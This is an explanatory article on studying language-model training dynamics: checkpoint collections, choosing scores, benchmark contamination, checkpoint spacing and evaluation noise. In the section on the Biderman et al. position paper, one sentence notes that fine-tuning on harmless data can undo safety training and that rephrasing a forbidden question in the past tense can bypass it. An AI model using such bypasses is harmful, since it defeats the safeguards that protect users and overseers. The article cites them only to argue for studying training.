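# How Language Model Capabilities Develop During Training, and How to Measure It

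## What happens during training and what checkpoints record

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. What it can do depends on its weights, which are usually billions of numbers. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and a researcher can load an old checkpoint and test it just like the finished model. A series of checkpoints from one run shows when the model became able to do a task and whether the ability developed gradually or suddenly. Researchers call the study of how models change during training "training dynamics". This research depends on a few open model families, because the companies that build the strongest models do not publish their checkpoints.

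### Learning to predict the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, a model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program knows which token really did come next, so it can score the prediction. The score is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For a text of N tokens:

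loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token | all tokens before it)

A model that gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token. At 1%, the loss is 4.6. Trott also calls this quantity surprisal in *How a model got its weights*.

The program averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that average, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each update is called a step, and the learning rate sets how far the weights move.

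*How an LLM becomes more coherent as we train it* (Thomas, 2026) shows the process on a small scale. Thomas trained a model with 163 million weights on about 3.2 billion tokens of web text. Each batch held 96 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 98,304 tokens a step, and the run took 33,164 steps. Thomas saved 57 checkpoints over two days and had each one continue the words "Every effort moves you". The untrained model produced unrelated words. At step 617 it produced mostly common ones, such as "to", "the" and "in", as one would expect. Trott points out that a model that knows nothing else about language can still lower its loss by favoring frequent words. At step 2,468 the continuation began "to a different country", and a third of the way through the run the model was writing grammatical self-help prose.

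Most of the fall in loss had happened by then. The rest of training went into things that are harder to see in a sample, such as whether the model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris or with Rouen. (Each sample was only 20 tokens long and involved random choices, so the series is an illustration and not a measurement.)

The learning rate usually changes during a run. Hugging Face trained *SmolLM3* (2025), a model with 3 billion weights, by raising the rate over the first 2,000 steps, holding it constant, and then lowering it to zero over the last tenth of training. Marin, a project that trains models in public, reports in its retrospective on an 8-billion-weight (8B) model that it lowered the rate for short periods to see how the model was doing, and that loss fell noticeably each time. Part of the difference between two checkpoints can therefore come from the learning rate when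 each was saved, rather than from the additional text the model has read.

### From raw text to an assistant

Next-token prediction on a large body of text is only the first stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all the stages for a model family from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, code and academic papers. Mid-training then used the same method on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, taught the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant.

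Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the replies in example conversations. SmolLM3's loss ignored the user's messages at this stage, so the model learned only to write replies. Preference training then uses pairs of replies to raise the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. For some of SmolLM3's pairs, Hugging Face took the better reply from a model with 32 billion weights and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. SmolLM3's supervised fine-tuning ran over about 8B tokens, compared with 11.2T in earlier training.

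Sources use the names of the training stages differently. Hugging Face counts all 11.2T tokens of one run as pretraining, although the share of web text fell from 85% to 63% during the run and the share of mathematics rose from 3% to 13%. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts only the first 8T tokens of the same run as pretraining and the rest as mid-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) defines post-training to include everything after the initial training on the pretraining corpus. The content of the stages can also overlap. The Olmo 3 team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training data, so even the base model has seen some of what post-training is supposed to add. When a score jumps at the border between two stages, the first thing to check is what changed in the data.

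### What a model can do and what a test shows

A capability is a kind of task that a model can do under stated conditions of prompting, sampling and scoring. A benchmark is a set of test questions, called items, with a scoring rule. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% for questions with four options. A learning curve plots the scores of successive checkpoints against steps, tokens, compute or loss.

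A benchmark score is sometimes poor evidence about a capability. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested small models with 14 million to 410 million weights on two sets of science questions. Every model stayed at chance level throughout training on the harder set, ARC Challenge, but accuracy on ARC Easy started to climb after about 1,000 steps. Someone who saw only the ARC Challenge results would conclude that the models had learned nothing about science.

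Marin's retrospective on its 32B model describes a stranger case. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, an early version scored 54.7% with the default prompt of a common testing program, about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. It did much better with another prompt layout. The team found that it had accidentally included GSM8K test questions in the training data, formatted in that second layout. The default layout contains calculation tags that the leaked copies lacked, and the model assigned those tags such low probability that its performance suffered. The default prompt therefore understated the model's arithmetic ability, but the higher score wasn't reliable either, because it came from questions in the training data. After the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the last part of training with clean data and better shuffling, the model scored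 69.1% with the default prompt.

Loss avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require a prompt layout or an answer key, but it is an average over very different tokens. Suppose that in a 1,000-token test text, ten tokens require the model to close a bracket that opened much earlier, ten require it to add two numbers, and the other 980 are ordinary. The invented figures below give the loss on each group at five checkpoints.

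| Checkpoint | Ordinary tokens (980) | Brackets (10) | Sums (10) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.85 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.85 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.72 |

The model learns brackets between checkpoints 2 and 3 and sums between checkpoints 4 and 5. Each time, the probability it gives to the right token rises from under 1% to about 37%. This lowers the loss on that skill's tokens by 4, but they make up only 10 of every 1,000 tokens, so the average loss falls by just 0.04. From one checkpoint to the next, the average falls by 0.29, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.13, a smooth, slowing decline with no bend when the model learns either skill. Detecting the skills requires scoring their tokens separately.

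### The public checkpoint collections

Because some developers publish their checkpoints, anyone can study how capabilities develop without training a model. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) made this field practical. It provides checkpoints for models of eight sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order, and for a second set trained on a version of the data without near-duplicates. It also includes a tool that reconstructs every training batch, so a researcher can look up exactly what data a model had been trained on before it learned something.

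| Collection | Model sizes | Training tokens before post-training | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B (16 models) | about 300B | 154 per model |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M (45 new runs) | about 300B | 154 per run, about 7,000 in all |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | about 4T in the main stage (7B) | at least 17 (7B) |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | about 6T | at least 41 |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11.2T | 118 from pretraining |
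| Marin 8B | 8B | 12.7T | six named ones |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 15T | the major intermediate ones |

The minimum counts for the two Ai2 families include the numbered base-model checkpoints that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists for its experiments. The earliest public checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B was saved 1B tokens into training, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). Marin's model card lists its six checkpoints, each saved at the end of a phase of the run. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model trained on text in 1,811 languages. Another collection, LLM360, includes two 7B models, Amber and Crystal. Amber's data is mostly natural language, while Crystal's leans toward code, so *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses the pair to study how data affects what a model learns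 and when.

Unlike the other collections, PolyPythias repeats its training runs. Each of its five model sizes has ten runs, counting the original, that differ in their seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. These runs mostly had similar average scores, but they agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement was only about 0.5 by the end of training, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A finding about which items a model can answer may therefore hold for one run but not another.

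The collections also differ in checkpoint spacing, which affects what they can show. *SmolLM3 Checkpoints* reports one checkpoint every 40,000 steps, or 94.4B tokens. An entire Pythia run would yield three checkpoints at that spacing. The small Pythia models begin to improve after about 2B tokens, so if SmolLM3 learned its first skills on a similar schedule, it did so long before its first public checkpoint. Marin saved its 8B model every 20,000 steps but raised the batch size twice, which increased the interval from about 84B tokens to about 336B. A learning curve plotted against steps would badly distort that run.

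The checkpoint files themselves are also worth checking. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that 10 of 40 checkpoints of BLOOM, an older family of multilingual models, were byte-for-byte duplicates under different step numbers. There was no way to tell which label was right, so the study dropped both checkpoints in each pair.

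Fewer checkpoints are public for post-training than for pretraining, but the number is growing. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate models for all four sizes of OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at the end of post-training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which covers a 16B model, both announce checkpoints from each major post-training stage.

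### The argument for studying training

Most research on language models still examines finished models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that this is a mistake. They compare current practice to film crews who put off problems on set and "fix it in post". Developers train on vast and lightly curated data, then patch unwanted behavior with fine-tuning or filters. These patches are brittle. Further fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training, and putting a forbidden question in the past tense can get around it. They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behavior, and they think the answer lies in the course of training. Part of their evidence is a 2026 result by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found in real training runs what the table of brackets and sums shows on a small scale.

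How would anyone know that such a science was making progress? The paper proposes three abilities, each harder than the last.

- **Predict**: forecast a property of the model before the run ends, and ideally before it starts.
- **Intervene**: notice during training that the model is heading somewhere undesirable, and redirect it.
- **Design**: choose the properties first, and then construct a training procedure that reliably produces them.

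Loss can already be predicted. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a 129B model's loss was within 1% of what the Marin team had publicly predicted. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced a prediction for the 535B model at the end of pretraining, due on December 1, 2026. This prediction is also for loss on Paloma, a collection of texts that Marin uses to measure it. Predicting what a model will be able to do is much harder.

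Intervention has partly succeeded in a few cases. The 2023 Pythia paper retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some runs with most pronouns switched to feminine forms, and gender bias fell on a targeted benchmark. When Marin's 32B run began to have sudden spikes in loss, several remedies failed before a change to the design of the attention layers at step 80,000 rescued it. That change fixed the stability of the run rather than a behavior of the model. Work on design has barely begun. The paper gives the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as official labor statistics do. Matching the training images to those statistics is not enough to achieve this, and nobody has a method that works.

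Biderman and colleagues concede that these abilities are necessary but not sufficient for understanding, since one can predict by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing why the curve holds. This weakens their own best example, because scaling laws, the formulas that predict loss from model size and compute, are largely curves of that kind. Scaling laws show that training is regular enough to study, which answers skeptics who think neural networks are too complex for any theory, but they are a much weaker answer to engineers who say that experiments and benchmarks suffice. Biderman and colleagues reply more modestly to people who work on safety under deadline pressure and cannot wait for a theory, saying that the science would supplement their safeguards rather than replace them.

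Repeating a training run is also expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32B Olmo 3 model once took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Ten runs with different seeds would cost around $27 million. Because of this kind of expense, van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights. Testing costs money too, and they evaluated only 27 of the 154 checkpoints in each run.

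Access is the harder problem, because money does not solve it. Companies that let the public download their models usually release only the final weights, and for Qwen 3 32B, a strong Chinese model, not even the base model was available when the Olmo 3 team made its comparison. The leading American laboratories mostly keep the weights of their best models private. Outside researchers therefore study models that are less advanced than the best ones. Feuer estimates that Marin's newest finished model, Snowball, is nine to fifteen months behind the best downloadable models of similar size. There is only limited evidence that findings carry over to more advanced models. van der Wal and colleagues saw the same broad phases of learning at all five of their model sizes, a thirtyfold range, but the largest of those models is still tiny by commercial standards.

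## Choosing what to score

The same checkpoint can seem to have learned a good deal or nothing at all, depending on how researchers score it. Lenient scores rise whenever the right words become more probable, while the strictest scores count only a finished, correct answer.

### From loss to exact answers

The table lists the main scores from loosest to strictest. Every probability p is conditional on the preceding text, and "best wrong" means the wrong answer with the highest probability.

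| Score | Formula | When it is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a text | −(1/tokens) × Σ ln p(correct token) | From the first steps onward |
| Bits per byte | −log₂ p(text) / bytes in the text | From the first steps onward |
| Probability of the correct answer | p(correct) | Early |
| Log-probability margin | ln p(correct) − ln p(best wrong) | Early to middle |
| Text ranking | 1 if the correct answer's text ranks first, otherwise 0 | Middle, then often levels off |
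| Letter choice | 1 if the correct letter has the highest p, otherwise 0 | Late |
| Exact generation | 1 if the written answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 | Usually last |

Bits per byte is a rescaled loss. Models split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are hard to compare. *Byte Language Models* (2026) therefore multiplies the loss by the number of tokens, divides by the number of bytes (about one per English letter) and divides by ln 2 to convert to bits. Bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) scored untrained models that give every token the same probability, and on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. The checkpoints of one run share a tokenizer, so on a fixed text their loss and bits per byte differ only by a constant factor.

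Developers often compute bits per byte only on the correct answers to a benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues did this when they used small models to choose training data for Olmo 3, because models that small scored at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. The method also works for long answers. As *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out, a model that cannot solve a problem can still assign a high probability to the next words of an expert's written solution. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that switching to bits per byte helped most on tasks that small models could not do at all.

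A model can give the correct answer a rising probability while still giving a wrong answer a higher one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models of up to 1B weights on 25 datasets to find which score, measured on a small model, best predicted which of two datasets would produce the more accurate 1B model. At most small scales, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, each did at least as well as any other score. The success of the total suggests that both scores were useful because they measured familiarity with the kind of text in the test. Accuracy and the margin (computed from probabilities rather than their logarithms) tended to overtake both over the last tenfold increase in compute. Continuous scores made the ranking of datasets about 80% predictable on two code benchmarks where accuracy had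 been useless, but they didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

### Ranking texts and choosing letters

There are two common ways to give a model a multiple-choice question. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation standard from Ai2, illustrates them with a question about what Earth's core is mostly made of. In the letter format, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D, and the model has to answer "B". In text ranking, the prompt contains only the question. The testing program puts each answer in turn after the word "Answer:" and checks which one the model gives the highest probability.

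Text ranking is close to what pretraining teaches. A model trained on enough text about the Earth will tend to give "iron" a higher probability than "quartz", even if it hasn't learned how a test works. To choose a letter, the model must also compare the options, pick one, and connect it to its label. A checkpoint that has learned the fact but not this skill still gives some letter the highest probability, but which letter has little to do with the content of the options. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, the checkpoint scores at chance level.

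*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a model's high score came entirely from a preference for the first option. HaluEval pairs a correct answer with an invented one, and the correct answer always comes first. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when it answered by letter, but 0.5% with the options reversed. With text ranking it scored 47.6%, which is about chance. On ARC-Easy, this model and two other small ones fell to chance when they had to choose letters.

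Gu and colleagues tested checkpoints from a single training run of OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. Text ranking gave a useful signal early, while letter accuracy stayed at chance until about 400B tokens. Letter accuracy then rose past text ranking, which leveled off. Finished models show the same pattern. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of 15 models were near chance with letters but above it with text ranking, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with text ranking. Text ranking has a ceiling because some questions make sense only when the model can see all the options, such as those that include "none of the above."

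The crossover also depends on the benchmark. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models without worked examples. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with text ranking. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a short scene, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with text ranking. The sizes of these gaps should be read with caution, because in the paper's sample prompts for MMLU, the text-ranking version also lacks the words "Question:" and "Answer:", which may have lowered its scores.

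OLMES scores each model both ways and keeps the better result, a rule that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows. This rule is reasonable for comparing finished models, but it can mislead on a learning curve. The curve switches from one test to the other where the two scores cross, and the bend at that point shows when the model learned to answer by letter, which may be long after it learned the subject. Plotting the two scores as separate curves avoids this problem.

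### One question at three checkpoints

Here is the question about Earth's core again, with invented figures for three checkpoints. Each answer is a single token, and "iron" is five bytes long, counting the space before it.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "iron" | 0.1% | 2% | 30% |
| Probability of "magma", "basalt", "quartz" | 0.4%, 0.2%, 0.1% | 1%, 0.4%, 0.2% | 2%, 0.5%, 0.5% |
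| Loss on "iron" | 6.91 | 3.91 | 1.20 |
| Bits per byte | 1.99 | 1.13 | 0.35 |
| Log-probability margin | −1.39 | +0.69 | +2.71 |
| Text ranked first | magma (wrong) | iron (right) | iron (right) |
| Letter chosen | A (wrong) | A (wrong) | B (right) |
| Answer the model writes | "the same" (wrong) | "the mantle" (wrong) | "iron and nickel" (wrong) |

Loss and bits per byte improve at every step. Text ranking first gives the correct answer at checkpoint 2, and letter choice does so at checkpoint 3. Exact generation is never scored as correct. The last checkpoint generated "iron and nickel", which is geologically correct, but an exact-match program marks it wrong because the reference answer is "iron". A more lenient program, or one that accepts any success in several attempts (pass@k), would give the model a higher score.

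Schaeffer and Koyejo offer a way to see what the falling bits consist of. They split the cost of a correct answer into three parts:

−log₂ p(answer) = −log₂ p(any of the options) − log₂ p(the correct option, if it is one of them) − log₂ p(this wording, if the option is correct)

They call these the format, decision and rendering terms. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on the decision term. In the example, each option has one wording, so the rendering term is zero. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the loss on "iron" falls by 3.9 bits. The format term accounts for 3.2 of those bits, so the model has mostly learned that the name of some material should come next. The decision term falls by only 0.7 bits because the model already preferred iron.

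### How the test can create a false trend

A change in prompt format can look like progress. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for Llama 3 8B, both labeled "25-shot ARC-Challenge" (25 worked examples in the prompt). The score was 60.2% when the test ranked the text of the answers and 78.6% when it used answer letters. A team that switched testing programs halfway through a training run could therefore record an 18-point gain with no change in the model.

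Even with a fixed format, scores can mislead because a model's preference for one answer can drift during training. Abbas and colleagues report that the correct answer is "yes" for 62% of the questions in the yes/no test BoolQ. A checkpoint that always answers yes would score 62%, and one that always answers no would score 38%, so the score could change by 24 points without any change in the model's ability. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ because models tended to flip between the two answers. For lettered questions, the solution is to repeat each one with the options in different positions and average the results.

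Worked examples in the prompt show the model what an answer should look like. OLMES uses five per benchmark, chosen by hand so that no answer letter dominates. Lee and colleagues tried up to ten and found that examples mostly raised scores in whichever format suited the benchmark less, though often not enough to match the other format. A curve will therefore rise too steeply if early checkpoints are tested with no examples and later ones with five. Even if every checkpoint gets five, later checkpoints may be better at copying the pattern of the examples, which would raise the score without any new knowledge of the subject. A second curve with no examples helps to check for this.

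Longer answers usually have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so testing programs often use length normalization, dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters. Another option is to subtract the log-probability of the same answer without the question, which helps when the correct answer has an unusual wording, such as "whirlpool bath" instead of "bathtub". The scoring method can affect when a model appears to learn something. At checkpoint 2 above, "iron" has a higher raw probability than "magma", so the model gets the question right. Per character, counting the space, "iron" scores −0.78 and "magma" −0.77, so the model gets it wrong and appears to learn the answer one checkpoint later.

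Abbas and colleagues found a much larger effect when they compared SmolLM2-1.7B with a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. On HaluEval, the compressed model was 9.8 points better when they ranked answers by average log-probability, but 13.6 points worse when they scored answer letters. With total log-probability, the difference was a statistically insignificant 0.8 points. The comparison between two checkpoints of one run could also depend on the scoring method. OLMES prescribes one normalization for each benchmark. This lowered its 15 models' scores by at most about one point on average, compared with picking the best method for each model afterwards.

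Test questions that leak into the training data can make scores rise, fall and rise again. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small models on 25B tokens, with and without five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP (a set of short programming tasks) in the first 2B. In the 1.5B model they tracked through training, scores spiked when the questions appeared in the data, then fell back to the level of the clean run. Viewed alone, the contaminated curve would look like a skill appearing and fading. Post-training on clean data then reopened a gap of more than two points between the contaminated and clean models in nearly every comparison. Part of that gap may be real learning, since after reinforcement learning the contaminated models also did somewhat better on similar tests that had not leaked. The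 error bars leave out variation between training runs, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that models forget much of what they gain from leaked questions, although questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect at the end. Some public base models retain a great deal. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four of them keep writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced other questions from the same tests word for word, with their answers, including 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval. Its average score over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four, at 85.17, but fell to the lowest, at 68.55, when every reproduced question was marked wrong. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but it also misses any leaked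 question that the model did not recite exactly. As a precaution, Ettinger and colleagues did not run four of their benchmarks on Olmo 3 until its release.

### Which scores to report together

Continuous scores improve early in training because they reflect every gain in probability, including gains that aren't useful yet. Strict scores are closer to what a user needs, but they can stay flat through a long period of learning and then seem to jump.

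Bits per byte can be a poor guide to benchmark scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 models that differed mainly in their tokenizers and found that bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in GSM8K scores. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) describes 1B models that read bytes instead of tokens and did worse on benchmarks despite better bits per byte. The link is probably tighter within one run, where the tokenizer stays the same, but the format term can still fall without any improvement in the model's choices. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports a trial with a 7B model in which a new ordering of the training data lowered bits per byte on code from 1.99 to 0.81 and raised it by 0.03 to 0.09 on general benchmarks. The team warns that the code figures indicate only a direction, because the two evaluations did not use matched samples. Even with matched samples, the drop in bits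 per byte would not show how many more of the model's programs would run.

A sensible rule is to report the scores in pairs, on the same questions at every checkpoint:

- Report bits per byte on the correct answers with the margin over the best wrong answer. If only the first improves, the model is probably getting used to the style of the answers.
- For multiple-choice tests, plot text ranking and letter accuracy as separate curves, and average the letter scores over several option orders.
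- When the model has to write its answer, report exact match alongside bits per byte on a reference solution.

The prompt, the worked examples and the normalization should stay fixed for the whole run, and at least one test should be too new to be in the training data. An improving continuous score is evidence only of partial learning until the strict score for the intended use also rises.

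## Choosing checkpoints and separating learning from noise

Two checkpoints of the same model rarely get the same score, even if the model has learned nothing between them. Anyone drawing a learning curve therefore has to decide which checkpoints to test and how large a difference to treat as real.

### How to space the checkpoints

Models change fastest at the start of training, where Pythia's checkpoints are closest together. Pythia provides 154 checkpoints for each model: the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every 1,000th step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so the full run covers about 300 billion.

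| Step | Tokens so far | Extra training before the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1M | 100% |
| 512 | 1.07B | 95% |
| 1,000 | 2.1B | 100% |
| 10,000 | 21B | 10% |
| 142,000 | 298B | 0.7% |

With 154 evenly spaced checkpoints, the first one after the untrained model would have come at about 2B tokens, roughly where the small Pythia models begin to improve on benchmarks, so the checkpoints would not show what the models learned before then. Doubling the step number at each checkpoint throughout the run would leave too few checkpoints late in training. The last two before the end would be steps 65,536 and 131,072, with nearly half the run between them.

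Few researchers have the resources to test every checkpoint. A sensible approach is to test widely spaced checkpoints first, then test more around any bend in the curve. The second round also helps check whether a bend is real, since one caused by a single unusual checkpoint will disappear when results from its neighbors are added to the plot.

### Steps, tokens or compute

The horizontal axis of a learning curve can show steps, tokens or compute. Within a run that keeps one batch size, the curve has the same shape whether it is plotted against steps or tokens, but comparisons across runs may depend on which is used. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on about 4M tokens a step and the 32B model on about 8M, so after 100,000 steps the smaller model had processed about 400B tokens and the larger one about 800B.

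A common estimate of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is 6 × weights × tokens. By that estimate, the 32B model had used about nine times as much compute as the 7B model at the same step. Pythia's models all train on the same number of tokens per step, but the 12B model still uses about 170 times as much compute as the 70M model to reach the same step.

Tokens are the best default measure of training progress for studying what a model had learned by a given point in its data. Compute is a better measure for finding which model size reaches an ability with the least compute. Steps are a safe measure only if the batch size never changes. *ZGCM-1*, which raised the batch size during training, calculated each checkpoint's position in tokens from its logs by multiplying the number of sequences processed by their length.

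### What a falling learning rate does to a curve

At a high learning rate, each update overshoots a little, so the weights keep jittering around better values. Developers usually lower the rate toward the end of a run, which lets the weights settle. Loss then drops faster than before, as it did in Marin's 8B run, and benchmark scores can rise.

Suppose a score climbs from 50% to 52% over the middle third of a run, then to 55% over the last tenth, while the learning rate falls. The final three-point gain combines what the model learned in that stretch with the effect of lowering the rate, so it doesn't show that the model learned fastest at the end. If the developers had lowered the rate at the 52% checkpoint instead, the model might have reached 54% there.

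Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, ran into the problem of comparing checkpoints at different learning rates when they tested a short warm-up on artificial text, such as nested brackets, before ordinary pretraining. They trained a 3B model on web text in one run of 21B tokens and another of 100B. At 21B tokens, the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak in the short run but was still at its peak in the long one. The warm-up's benefit, averaged over ten benchmarks, was 1.9 points in the short run and 1.2 in the long one. Chance may explain part of the gap, but they warn against comparing the two sets of results. They also recalculated their main results without the final checkpoint, where the learning rate was low. For the 500M models, the average benefit fell from 0.83 points to 0.64, so the warm-up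 still helped.

The shape of the learning-rate schedule determines how much of a curve is usable. *ZGCM-1* held its main learning rate constant throughout general pretraining, so settling cannot explain the shape of its curves, though a change in its data at about 1T tokens might. Olmo 3 used a cosine schedule, in which the rate declines smoothly for almost the whole run, so no two of its checkpoints are in quite the same condition and there is no single point where a researcher could split the curve in two. The cleanest remedy is to start a branch from each checkpoint of interest, train it briefly with the same falling learning rate, and test the resulting model. This requires extra training and the optimizer's saved state as well as the weights.

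### Where the noise comes from

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a model that answers with some randomness may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation due to the choice of questions data noise, and the variation between a model's answers to the same question prediction noise. Averaging over several answers to each question reduces prediction noise, but nothing done with a fixed set of questions reduces data noise.

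Scores also vary with the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Even within one run, each batch shifts the weights toward the examples it contains, so neighboring checkpoints get somewhat different questions right. *Signal and Noise* reports that a 1B model's accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.

**Items.** For accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is:

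standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points with 50 questions and 1.3 points with 1,425. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 50% on 50 questions is compatible with a true accuracy from 36% to 64%.

Both question counts come from *ZGCM-1*, a 7B model whose developers tested 54 checkpoints between 0.04T and 4.19T tokens. To save time, they used fixed subsets of the benchmarks. Each score below is a percentage averaged over five neighboring checkpoints, and the last column gives the formula's result for the final score.

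| Benchmark | Items | 0.04–0.07T tokens | About 1.0T | About 2.5T | 3.67–4.18T | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1,425 | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 1.3 |
| HellaSwag | 1,004 | 24.6 | 42.8 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 1.6 |
| Minerva Math | 50 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 32.8 | 38.4 | 6.9 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 6.8 |

MMLU made 92% of its total gain by 2.5T tokens, while the mathematics scores kept rising. The team warns that one question moves the score by two points on the 50-item tests, so only the overall trend is meaningful. Averaging five checkpoints does not solve this, because all five answered the same 50 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, they raise the average as much as they raise the individual scores.

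The averages also cover different amounts of training. The first five checkpoints lie within 0.03T tokens of each other, while the last five span about 0.5T, so the last average blurs any changes within that window.

**Comparing two checkpoints.** The standard errors above apply to a single score. When two checkpoints answer the same questions, most of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out, and only the questions on which they differ help show which is better. In an invented example, 90 of the 1,425 MMLU questions go from wrong to right between two checkpoints and 53 go from right to wrong. The net gain of 37 questions, or 2.6 points, is about what ZGCM-1 actually gained after 2.5T tokens.

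If a researcher treats the scores as two separate tests, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. The gain is then only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. The paired calculation, where b questions improved and c got worse, is:

standard error of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of 0.84 points, so the same gain is now 3.1 standard errors. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, pairing can reveal differences several times smaller. But a paired test only shows that these two checkpoints differ on this kind of question. Drift could have caused the difference, and testing the checkpoints on either side can show whether it did.

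**Seeds.** Starting weights and data order seem to matter about equally. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300M model five times with new starting weights, five times with a new data order, and five times with both. The standard deviations of the final loss were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082. If the two effects were independent and additive, changing both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs per condition are too few to rule that out, but the paper interprets the results to mean that a small disturbance of either kind is enough to produce most of the variation.

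Seed variation can be larger than the error bar that benchmark tables usually show. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with different seeds, using the same data, settings and benchmark and removing randomness from the answers. The scores varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error would suggest. The team had been comparing recipes without accounting for this variation. Van der Wal and colleagues also found outliers among the PolyPythias runs. For certain skills, the seed can determine whether the model learns them at all.

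**Test settings** can shift results as much as random error can, even though the evaluator chooses them. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) varied eight aspects of the test setup on checkpoints of 26 models with 2B weights, and found that the setup could change which training corpus looked better.

### Heineman's signal-to-noise ratio

A benchmark can have thousands of items and still be useless for comparing models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at Ai2 proposed a way to measure this in *Signal and Noise* (August 2025). Their definitions are:

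signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints of one run / their mean score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

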